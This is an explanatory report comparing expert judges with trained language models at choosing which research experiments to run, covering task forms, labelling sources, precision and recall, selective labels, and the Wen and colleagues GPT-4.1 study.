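# Comparing expert judges with trained models at prioritising experiments

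## What does it mean to compare experts and models at prioritising experiments?

Prioritising experiments means deciding which proposed experiments to run when there isn't enough money, time or computing power to run them all. Research groups usually leave this to experienced people, who rely on their knowledge of the field and their sense of what tends to work. Several groups have tested whether an AI model decides better. Typically they show people and models the same proposals, then check both sets of choices against a record of which proposals were worth running.

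Researchers need to prioritise experiments because ideas take much less work to produce than to test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) points out that many promising ideas in AI research fail when implemented, and that implementing an idea is the only way to be sure whether it works. Software agents have widened the gap. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write a new candidate program quickly but then need hours or days on a graphics processor (GPU) to learn how good it is. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) starts from the same constraint, that running hundreds of experiments is impractical and researchers have to filter ideas beforehand.

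In this report, a candidate experiment is a proposed experiment that has not yet been run and competes for a limited budget. A predictor is the expert, panel or model that chooses which candidates to run.

### Four forms of the task

The simplest version of the task is to pick the better of two ideas. Wen and colleagues describe two research ideas, for instance two methods of "jailbreaking" (getting a language model past its safeguards), and ask which one does better on more of a given set of benchmarks. Scoring is easy, and random guessing gets 50%. However, the choice doesn't show how good either idea is, since both may be useless or both excellent.

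In the accept-or-reject form, the predictor judges each candidate separately. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 language models whether each proposal was methodologically sound. A model could accept any number of proposals, so its approval rate depended heavily on how strict it was. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 91.8% of the proposals that reviewers had rated sound and 74.0% of those rated unsound. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36.2% and 19.9%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from about 18 points to 16, so on average the stricter prompt made the models more reluctant to approve proposals but no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

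A ranking orders the whole list without setting a cut-off, so the same ranking can justify quite different amounts of testing. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), an economic model of discovery, treats research as prediction followed by costly testing. It summarises the predictions as a curve on which the chance of success falls from the best-ranked candidate to the worst. If a test costs *c* and a success is worth *V*, a group that wants every worthwhile success should test down the list until the chance of success drops below *c*/*V*. A group that needs only one success, and can test one candidate at a time, should work down the same list and stop at the first success.

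Finally, a predictor may have to choose experiments in rounds within a budget, seeing each result before choosing again. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests people and models this way, so it measures skill at interpreting results as well as skill at choosing experiments. One form can also contain another. At each step of the search that Foster and colleagues study, an agent writes 15 candidate programs, a model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and only the winner is run.

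Success at one form of prioritisation does not guarantee success at another. A ranking shows which of two candidates is better, but pairwise comparisons alone cannot show which candidates are worthwhile.

### The parts of a comparison

Every comparison of experts and models has six parts: the candidates, the predictors, the information each predictor gets, the labels (the recorded answers used to score each choice), the metric, and the human baseline (the measured performance of the people the model is compared with). Changing any of them can change the winner or the margin, and the study by Wen and colleagues shows most of these effects.

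Experts and models should be compared on the same candidates. Wen and colleagues' system scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, but 64.4% on the 45 pairs from language-processing research that human experts also judged. Only the lower score can be compared with the experts' score. The choice of predictor matters just as much, because "a model" can mean a general model that is only prompted or one trained on past outcomes of the same task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did about as well as a coin toss until Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs. The information a predictor receives also affects its score. On a set of 600 pairs, the untrained GPT-4.1 scored 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the whole papers. A score means little if there is leakage, meaning that the answer reached the predictor in a way that would be impossible in real use.

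The choice of human baseline changed the system's margin over experts the most. A majority vote of five experts got 48.9% of the 45 pairs right, or about 22 pairs. Taking only the best expert on each topic gives 60.0%, or about 27. The system got 29, so its lead shrinks from seven pairs to two. The 60.0% somewhat overstates the experts' accuracy, since Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on the same pairs. Both baselines are reasonable, but the system "beats experts by a large margin" only when compared with the majority vote.

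The two main kinds of label are realised outcomes, which come from running the experiment, and expert preferences, which come from asking experts which candidate they favour. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) labels pairs of AI safety proposals by expert preference, and there the best model still trails human researchers. The choice of metric can also matter. Jaffe and Sherburn score the same runs by compute multiplier (the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needs) and by final score relative to the expert. Leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their relative final score has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

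Psychologists worked through much of this decades ago. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or statistical rules better predict how people will behave, given a fixed body of data and a short list of possible outcomes. Meehl required that both sides get the same information, as Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, emphasise his distinction between gathering data and combining it, since a clinician can be better at making observations and still be worse at combining them. In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored parole applicants in Illinois by summing 21 yes-or-no factors. The sum matched or beat two prison psychiatrists, who could answer "uncertain" while the sum covered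 every applicant. A later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Recht also cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured statistics, 10% favoured clinicians and the rest came out about even. But he thinks the contest is close to rigged, because once everyone agrees to score by averages over many cases, the best strategy is to predict the past rate for each group of similar cases, which is what a statistical rule does. That argument assumes that the future resembles the past, and I expect this to be less true in research, since people often propose an experiment because nobody has run one like it.

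### Base rate, precision, recall and pairwise accuracy

Suppose a group has 200 candidate experiments, of which 20 are worth running. The base rate, the share of candidates worth running, is 10%. An expert picks 30, and 12 of them prove worthwhile.

| | Worth running | Not worth running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert picks | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Expert rejects | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

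Precision is the share of chosen candidates that are worth running, here 12 of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of worthwhile candidates that the expert chose, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Thirty random picks would contain three worthwhile candidates on average, for a precision of 10% and a recall of 15%, so this expert is four times as good as chance on both measures. Accuracy doesn't show this advantage, because the expert is right about 174 of the 200 candidates (87%), while someone who rejected them all would be right about 180 (90%).

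The expert also picked 18 of the 180 candidates not worth running, a false alarm rate of 10%. This rate and the 60% recall, which both result from the expert's choices, are together called the expert's operating point. An equally skilled expert who was stricter or more lenient would have a different operating point.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the predictor names the better candidate. The pool contains 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs of a worthwhile candidate and one that is not. The expert ranked 1,944 of these pairs correctly and 144 wrongly. In the other 1,512, the expert picked both candidates or neither, and a coin toss would get half of those right, which brings the total to 2,700 of 3,600, or 75%.

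The same choices therefore have a precision of 40% and a pairwise accuracy of 75%. The difference comes from the base rate. If 100 of the 200 candidates were worth running, and the expert kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would rise to about 86% while pairwise accuracy stayed at 75%. A group therefore can't infer from a good pairwise score how many of its chosen experiments will be worth running.

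The choice between precision and recall can also reverse a result. In the data of Ho and colleagues, 58% of proposals count as sound. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B approved 99.4% of the sound proposals and 98.0% of the unsound ones, so its recall was nearly perfect but its precision was 59%, barely above the 58% it would get by approving everything. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved 74.6% of the sound proposals and 35.4% of the unsound ones, for a precision of about 75%. Llama wins on recall and GPT-5.4 on precision, but few people would want Llama as a filter because it rejects almost nothing. Precision at recall avoids this problem by setting each predictor's cut-off to reach the same recall before comparing their precision.

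### Predicting the outcome and judging the worth

The description of the pool left "worth running" undefined. Sometimes it means "likely to succeed", as when a company searching for a working drug mostly wants the candidates that will work. But an experiment can also be worth running for what it would teach, which may be nothing if success is certain and can be the answer to an important question even if the experiment fails.

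Statisticians have a standard way to put a number on this. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, was concerned with experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. His measure is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the uncertainty one expects to have left afterwards. For a hypothesis that is true with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

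H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and the expected information gain of an experiment is H(*p*) minus the average of H over the beliefs that its possible results would produce. If the experiment will settle the matter completely, the gain is just H(*p*). That is 1 bit when the odds are even, 0.29 bits when the researcher is already 95% sure, and 0.08 bits at 99%. The formula says nothing about whether the question was worth asking, or what the experiment costs.

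*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) shows that an experiment can miss its success threshold and still be informative, or pass it and be inconclusive. Language models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers and set a threshold for each result in advance. Other models then ran the experiments and reviewed the evidence. Among the methodologically sound experiments, the reviewers found the evidence informative in 50% of those that missed their threshold, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in 20% of those that passed. Some of this mismatch depends on where the threshold was set. Four of the experiments tested the same effect, and the reviewers read all four as supporting it, but three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points while the fourth failed with a threshold of 8. No humans judged any of this, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

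A predictor can forecast well without being good at choosing experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Ibis0 to give well-calibrated probabilities for biological hypotheses, so that roughly 70% of the claims it rates at 70% turn out true. When they asked Ibis0 which experiment to look at next, it did no better than models without that training. No model prompted in this way gained more than 0.062 bits from its first experiment, against 0.023 for a random choice. When they instead used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate each candidate's expected information gain and chose the highest, the first experiment gained 0.155 bits. This comparison is biased towards the calculated choice, because they also used a version of Ibis0 to measure the gains. When measured by belief in the correct answer,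 the calculated choice only slightly outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 choosing directly.

Worth can reasonably be defined in other ways. Ho and colleagues ask only whether a design can test its hypothesis, so a well-designed test of a false idea should pass. When Foster and colleagues check their models against past searches, they credit a candidate program with the best score that it or any program later built from it achieved. A program that does badly at first but leads to a high-scoring one then counts as a good pick. They acknowledge that this label is biased, because the original search built more often on programs with strong early scores, which gave those programs more chances to lead to high-scoring ones.

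## What decides which experiment was the right one to run?

Researchers can label a candidate experiment by running it, by asking experts or other models, or by using the published results, the paper's citations or the journal's rank. A predictor can win on one kind of label and lose on another, so the meaning of a win depends on the label used.

| Source of the label | What the winner did better | Main weakness |
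|---|---|---|
| Running the experiment | Foresaw the result | High cost, and someone must still judge what the result is worth |
| Expert preference | Picked what experts favour | Experts often misjudge ideas nobody has tried |
| Audit by models | Picked what other models favour | Judge and predictor may share the same habits |
| Published results | Foresaw which method had better reported numbers | No record of work that nobody ran or published |
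| Citations | Foresaw which papers others would cite | Topic, venue and authors' networks affect the count |
| Journal tier | Foresaw which journals accepted the work | Depends on editors' tastes and on where authors submit |

### How ratings change once someone runs the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts' ratings of an idea hold up once somebody carries it out. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and the rest by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated the agent's ideas higher.

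Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics that person had chosen. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it. 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had produced the ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
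|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 19 human ideas and 24 model ideas, that lead could be due to chance. The lead is significant on most measures if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but this overstates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews.

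Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed that the method would work. Those who saw the finished project could check, and they also noticed missing baselines, poor metrics and high computing requirements. Changes made along the way explain little of the drop, since the researchers altered about three details per idea in both groups. In six of the model's ideas, they replaced a planned evaluation by human raters with an automatic one, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

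A group that had chosen by the first ratings would have favoured the model's ideas and gained nothing from it. The first and second ratings were only weakly correlated in most cases, so a predictor could reproduce experts' first impressions perfectly and still choose badly. This is a reason to be cautious about any expert-preference label, including those Baig and colleagues collected for AI safety proposals. However, the second ratings are also expert opinion, though better informed.

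### What the experts get to see

Asking experts for their preferences still costs much less than running experiments, and experts can rate candidates that nobody has run. Their answers depend on what they see. Ho and colleagues took most of their soundness labels from conference reviewers, who had read the full papers, including the results. They also asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

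The percentages Ho and colleagues report imply that the two labels agree on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. In 50 of the 67 disagreements, the reviewers had rated the work sound while the researcher who saw only the plan called it unsound. Good results may have made the reviewers more generous about the method, or the full paper may have settled doubts that the plan left open. Agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower than 80%, because Ho and colleagues had dropped papers with middling scores or disagreement among reviewers.

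The plan-only label fits the real decision better in one respect, since nobody choosing an experiment has seen its results. But if the full paper settled real doubts, the reviewers' label describes the work more accurately, and a predictor that matches the plan-only label would repeat the experts' mistakes.

### Models as judges

Models can label thousands of candidates cheaply, but they tend to be lenient. When Ho and colleagues scored their 12 language models against the plan-only labels, the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals the researchers had called unsound. The leniency is therefore not just a side effect of reviewers having seen the results.

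The source of the labels matters because the labels set the base rate. The base rate is 58% by the reviewers' scores, but if the labels came from the models' average approvals, it would be about 84% with the ordinary prompt and 29% with the strict one. A precision figure would be impossible to interpret if its labels changed this much with the wording of a prompt.

Access to the literature didn't fix the problem. ScholarEval searches for related work before it scores an idea, but at its lower cut-offs it rated nearly everything as sound. At a stricter cut-off, it still approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals for which it found enough literature. Models catch gross errors more reliably than subtle ones. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and gave them experiments that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

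In rTaste, Kanke let the model judges see the results before judging. He gave seven new papers on language processing to six recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments, gave the probability that each would pass its threshold, and ranked them. One of the 84 attempts failed at the start, leaving 83 lists and 415 experiments.

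Another model then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU. All but three produced a result. Three models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) audited the results and ranked the five experiments on each list by research value.

The agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite on 38% of the lists, compared with 20% for a random pick. Always taking the experiment that the agent wrote first works about as well. The agent's top choice beat that rule by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so its lead over a random pick is not clear evidence of skill at choosing experiments. Top choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new all at once, a standard that 194 of the 415 experiments met.

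The order in which agents wrote down the experiments explains much of how they ranked them. On 47% of the lists, agents gave first place to the experiment they had written first, and they tended to write the obvious experiments first. Kanke had asked all six models to list follow-up experiments using only the paper. Of the experiments agents wrote first, 61% appeared on the models' lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. First choices were also safer, with 47% passing their threshold, compared with 29% of last choices.

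The agents' forecasts were better than their rankings. Kanke evaluated them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while always forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

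Even the 38% may be too high. The auditors also ranked obvious experiments and those that had passed higher, so they may have agreed with the agents partly because both favoured safe experiments. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a researcher would have chosen better from the same lists. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them.

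### Published results and citations

Published papers provide many labels without new experiments. Wen and colleagues used reported benchmark results, so their system succeeded by predicting which of two methods scored better.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) treated the topics and approaches that researchers chose as the right answers. They gave agents built on six models the literature of four AI research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how well these anticipated the papers published in 2026. For a human baseline, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on the literature they cited and 18% on the ideas themselves. The baseline for ideas is low, as other 2026 papers matched only 11% to 14% of a typical paper's content, depending on the area, with rarer matches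 counting for more.

A high score on this test means that a model proposes what researchers were about to do anyway, which could reflect good judgement or mere conformity. Of the six models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. To find out whether unmatched proposals were missed opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers score 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, unmatched proposals scored 37.9 overall and matched ones 39.2, with a wider gap on expected success (46.6 against 54.2).

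Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked ones. The evidence is thin, because nobody ran the proposals and scores for expected success are the kind of guess that proved unreliable in the study by Si and colleagues. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so the scoring was only partly blind.

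Citations at least record what other researchers found useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 696,758 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts, rewarding it for each right answer. On 728 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 60.3% to 75.3%, and of a larger version from 66.3% to 80.6%. Tong and colleagues report that their model beats prompted commercial models such as GPT-5.2, and that its skill carries over to later papers and to pairs labelled by peer-review scores.

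This is a large improvement, but the task differs from choosing an experiment. Abstracts usually report the results, so Scientific Judge mostly assesses finished work. The label is also only an approximation to what Tong and colleagues want to predict. They define a paper's impact as

I(*p*) = Σ E[*c*ₜ(*p*)], summed over all years *t* after publication,

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t*. The training pairs use citations received so far, which favours work that catches on early.

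TastyBench, a much smaller benchmark, directly measures citation velocity, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's cumulative citations over its first 15 months. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations, so it excludes complete failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared short summaries of the papers in pairs, and all three were poor at ranking them by citation velocity. No people attempted the task. Citation velocity is useful for identifying methods that others can adopt quickly, but it misses important work that is slower to catch on.

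### Journal tier

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the venue and the authors' networks, so they use the rank of the journal that accepted the work instead. Their main test has 120 pitches from management research, 30 from each of four tiers of journal. Experts on their team sorted the 19 source journals into tiers. Each pitch gives the research question and theoretical framing of a published article, without its methods, results, authors or journal, and the predictor has to name the journal's tier.

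The expert panel was 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. A second panel of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers each rated about 15. Gong and colleagues also prompted 11 leading models and fine-tuned four others on 4,479 management pitches labelled with their tier.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Pitches scored |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | – |
| 11 prompted models, average | 31.1% | 120 |
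| Best prompted model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% | 120 |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% | about 15 each |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% | 103 |
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% | 8 each |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% | 89 |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% | 120 |

The best fine-tuned model beat the editors' vote by 17.6 points. The two scores don't cover the same pitches, because Gong and colleagues left the 31 tied pitches out of the editors' score. This probably raised the editors' score, since tied pitches are likely to be the hard ones. On the other hand, each pitch had only 3.2 editors' ratings on average, so the majority was often two people out of three.

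The trained models beat the editors at predicting where papers appear. They had learned from thousands of examples of how management journals sort research by topic and framing, while the editors relied on experience and a rubric. Editors also accept papers partly for their methods and results, which the pitches leave out. Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of true quality. A model like this could help an author decide where to submit, but the tier labels can't be used to test whether it would find the projects most worth funding.

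Asking for an exact tier also penalises judges who get the order right but draw the boundaries in different places. Six of the 11 prompted models never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked models to pick the better of two pitches, untrained GPT-4.1 got 76.0% of 300 pairs right and its fine-tuned version got 84.3%. Training still helped, but the untrained model could clearly recover some of the ranking without it. Similarly, the editors' agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed moderately on the order (0.31 on a comparable scale).

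Labels of this kind also become outdated. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The model trained on older papers assigned the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the journals.

### When only the chosen experiments have results

Results, citations and journal tiers exist only for work that somebody chose to do, so if a group runs only the experiments its expert picked, nobody learns what the rejected ones would have shown. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial.

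In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. He could easily check the model's decision when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, because the company knew whether the borrower repaid. He couldn't check it when the model would have made a loan that the officers refused, because there was no repayment record.

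The earlier pool of 200 candidates shows how this favours whoever made the original choice. The expert picked 30, of which 12 were worth running. Suppose a model also picks 30, of which 14 are worth running, and 12 of its 30 picks were also the expert's.

| | Worth running | Not worth running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Only the expert picks | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Only the model picks | 7 | 11 | 18 |
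| Neither picks | 1 | 151 | 152 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model is better, with a precision of 47% against the expert's 40% and a recall of 70% against 60%. But the group ran only the expert's 30 picks, so it has results for just the first two rows. It knows of 12 worthwhile experiments, all chosen by the expert, so the expert's recall appears to be 100% and the model's 58%. If the group counts experiments it never ran as failures, its estimate of the model's precision is 23%, which is too low. If it ignores them, the estimate is 58%, which is too high.

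Without more data, the group can only say that the model's precision is between 23% and 83% (7 to 25 successes out of 30). D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the width of such a range depends on how many cases people rejected that the system would have accepted. A model is therefore harder to evaluate when it picks many experiments the expert rejected, and such a model might be much better or much worse than the expert.

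Selective labels also distort training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records learns how often a case succeeds given that a person chose it, not how often such cases succeed in general. The problem gets worse if the person knew something that the records leave out, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats as a separate difficulty. Suppose an expert ran only experiments for which a colleague had seen a promising pilot result. If the records omit the pilot results, the rejected experiments look the same as the chosen ones, so a model trained on the records would overestimate how often the rejected ones would succeed.

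The cleanest remedy is to run every experiment, as Kanke did, but this is realistic only when experiments are cheap. In his study, proposing and running a list of five experiments cost about $15 on average when an agent worked alone. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per idea before computing costs.

When running every experiment costs too much, a group can run those that either the experts or the model picked, plus a random sample of the rest. In the example, running the 18 candidates that only the model picked would give the exact precision of both predictors. Recall also depends on the 152 that neither picked. The group could run 38 of these, a quarter, and count each success as four. The sample has to be random, because choosing the more promising rejects by hand would make the results depend on someone's judgement again.

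Even then the estimate of recall is rough. The model's true recall is 70%. There is a 75% chance that the sample misses the one worthwhile candidate, which gives an estimate of 74%. If the sample includes it, the estimate is 61%. The expert scores lower than the model in both cases.

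## Can a fine-tuned model pick the better of two AI research ideas more often than experts?

The most direct evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further on examples of this task) and gave it a tool for searching the literature. The system picked the better idea in 64.4% of 45 pairs of language-processing ideas, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts and 60.0% for the best expert on each topic.

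### Turning papers into pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues collected papers from ten leading conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to discard papers that didn't report experiments on competing methods. For each remaining paper, Claude extracted the research goal, the names of the methods compared and their scores, mostly from the results tables.

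Claude then wrote a summary of each method. Authors tend to describe their own method at length and its rivals in a sentence or two, sometimes unfavourably, so summaries based on one paper could reveal which method its authors preferred. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues took each rival method's description from the paper that introduced it, and dropped the method if they couldn't find that paper. They also told Claude to leave all results out of the summaries.

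Both methods in each pair came from the same paper. Scores from different papers can differ for reasons unrelated to the idea, such as the number of parameters each team trained. Authors who test two methods in one paper usually keep such settings the same.

In each pair, the method that won on more benchmarks is labelled better. Wen and colleagues removed ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. The test pairs have 3.4 benchmarks on average, so most labels come from three or four results. The size of each win doesn't affect the label, so a method that is ahead by a tenth of a point on two benchmarks and behind by ten points on a third is still labelled better, although many groups would rather build the other one.

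To keep the model from relying on memorized results, Wen and colleagues split the data at June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The 6,000 training pairs come from before that date, and every test pair contains at least one idea published after it. The other idea can be older, so the model may have been trained on a lot of material about it, which a researcher would also know.

Sixteen students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the test pairs against the original papers. They earned $5 per check, but if a second student found a mistake, $3 of that went to the second student. Over four rounds of rechecking, each on 400 randomly chosen examples, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common mistake was misreading whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is a good result for a new jailbreak but a bad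 one for a new defence. Nobody checked the training pairs. Their error rate is probably above 11%, since the students had already corrected the test pairs once before the first round.

Wen and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 with the same test set of 1,585 pairs and the same scores.

### What searching and fine-tuning added

In the search tool, a language model reads the research goal and the two ideas, then writes a query. At least one of the ideas is new, so the model can't look for a direct comparison and instead looks for similar methods or studies of an idea's components. A search engine returns 15 papers, all published before June 2024. The language model summarises each one in relation to the query, discards the irrelevant ones and decides whether to search again.

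Without fine-tuning or search, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on the 600 test pairs. Summaries of whole papers found by search raised its score by 11 points, while abstracts alone lowered it by about 3. Wen and colleagues found that the abstracts made the model favour older ideas.

Fine-tuning helped much more, raising GPT-4.1's score on the full test set from about 52% with the search tool to 77.0%. The training examples gave the correct answer for each pair but no explanation. Other models without fine-tuning, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, had the same search tool and did about as well as GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, or slightly better.

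The same training helped an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, much less. Its knowledge ends in September 2021, and it went from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field. They also argue that the older model's small gain shows the data contains no trivial shortcut. This is some evidence against very simple shortcuts, but a stronger model could still use subtler ones.

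Wen and colleagues also trained the model to reason before answering. GPT-4.1 wrote several chains of reasoning for each training pair, and they discarded those that reached the wrong answer. They then trained the model on one of the remaining chains, chosen either at random or by a language model. This method has worked well in mathematics, but here the scores were 48.0% and 47.8%, lower than without any training. This is probably because a model that is close to guessing between two answers often reaches the right one through bad reasoning, so discarding only the chains with wrong answers leaves a lot of bad reasoning in the training data.

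As a result, the best version of the system picks an idea without giving reasons. A research group could use it to rank a list of ideas, but couldn't check why it ranked one above another.

### Why random guessing can score 25%

Language models often change their answer when the two options swap places. Wen and colleagues therefore asked the model about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted it as correct only if it picked the better idea both times.

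Under this rule, someone who tosses a new coin for each order has a 25% chance (½ × ½) of being right both times, and a model that always picks the first option scores 0%. A guesser scores 50% only by tossing one coin per pair and choosing the same idea in both orders.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a score of 52% is about twice what fresh coin tosses would get. To see what it implies, let *c* be the share of pairs on which a model gives the same answer in both orders, and let *a* be its accuracy on those pairs. Its score is then

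*s* = *c* × *a*

If GPT-4.1 had been consistent on 80% of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean it was right on 65% of those consistent pairs. Wen and colleagues don't report how consistent it was, so its real ability is unclear.

It's also possible to work out how the model would do on an ordinary test that shows each pair once, in a random order. When a model gives different answers in the two orders, exactly one of them is right. Its ordinary accuracy is therefore

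*s* + (1 − *c*)/2

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* provides the numbers needed for this calculation. Mule and colleagues used the same scoring rule on a similar task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5. The last column of this table comes from the formula above.

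| Model | Same answer in both orders | Accuracy on those pairs | Score under the two-order rule | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 29% | 69% | 20.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 89% | 69% | 61.1% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 94% | 82% | 77.1% | 80% |

Fine-tuning improved Qwen3-8B by 57 points under the two-order rule, but by about 24 points in ordinary accuracy. More than half of the 57-point gain therefore came from the model no longer changing its answer with the order of the ideas, and the rest from choosing better. Before fine-tuning, the model was as accurate as GPT-5 on the pairs where its answer stayed the same, although those may have been mainly the easier pairs. Some of GPT-4.1's rise from 52% to 77% could also come from more consistent answers.

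Consistency still matters to a group that wants to use such a model, since a preference that depends on the order of the options is useless. But the two-order rule counts having no clear preference as a mistake, which makes untrained models look less knowledgeable than they are.

This rule didn't apply to the experts. Wen and colleagues describe only one prediction per expert for each pair, so an unsure expert still had an even chance of being right, whereas the system got no credit for a pair if its answers differed. The rule therefore can't explain why the system won, and without it the system's lead would have been the same or larger.

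### Who the experts were and what they did

Wen and colleagues chose five popular topics in natural language processing: long-context models, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models. They drew 6 to 12 pairs of ideas for each topic from the test set and recruited five researchers per topic. Of these researchers, 68% had published on their assigned topic, and the others had read widely about it. All 25 had written between 2 and 90 papers, with an average of 18.6.

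For each pair, the expert first reported whether they had already read about either idea, then picked one and wrote a short reason. Each judgement took 9.1 minutes on average. Wen and colleagues paid each expert $50 per completed topic, which was about nine pairs and 80 minutes of work, or about $37 an hour. They mention no bonus for correct answers, although they gave the students who checked the data a financial incentive to be careful. They excluded three of the 225 judgements because the expert had read about both ideas.

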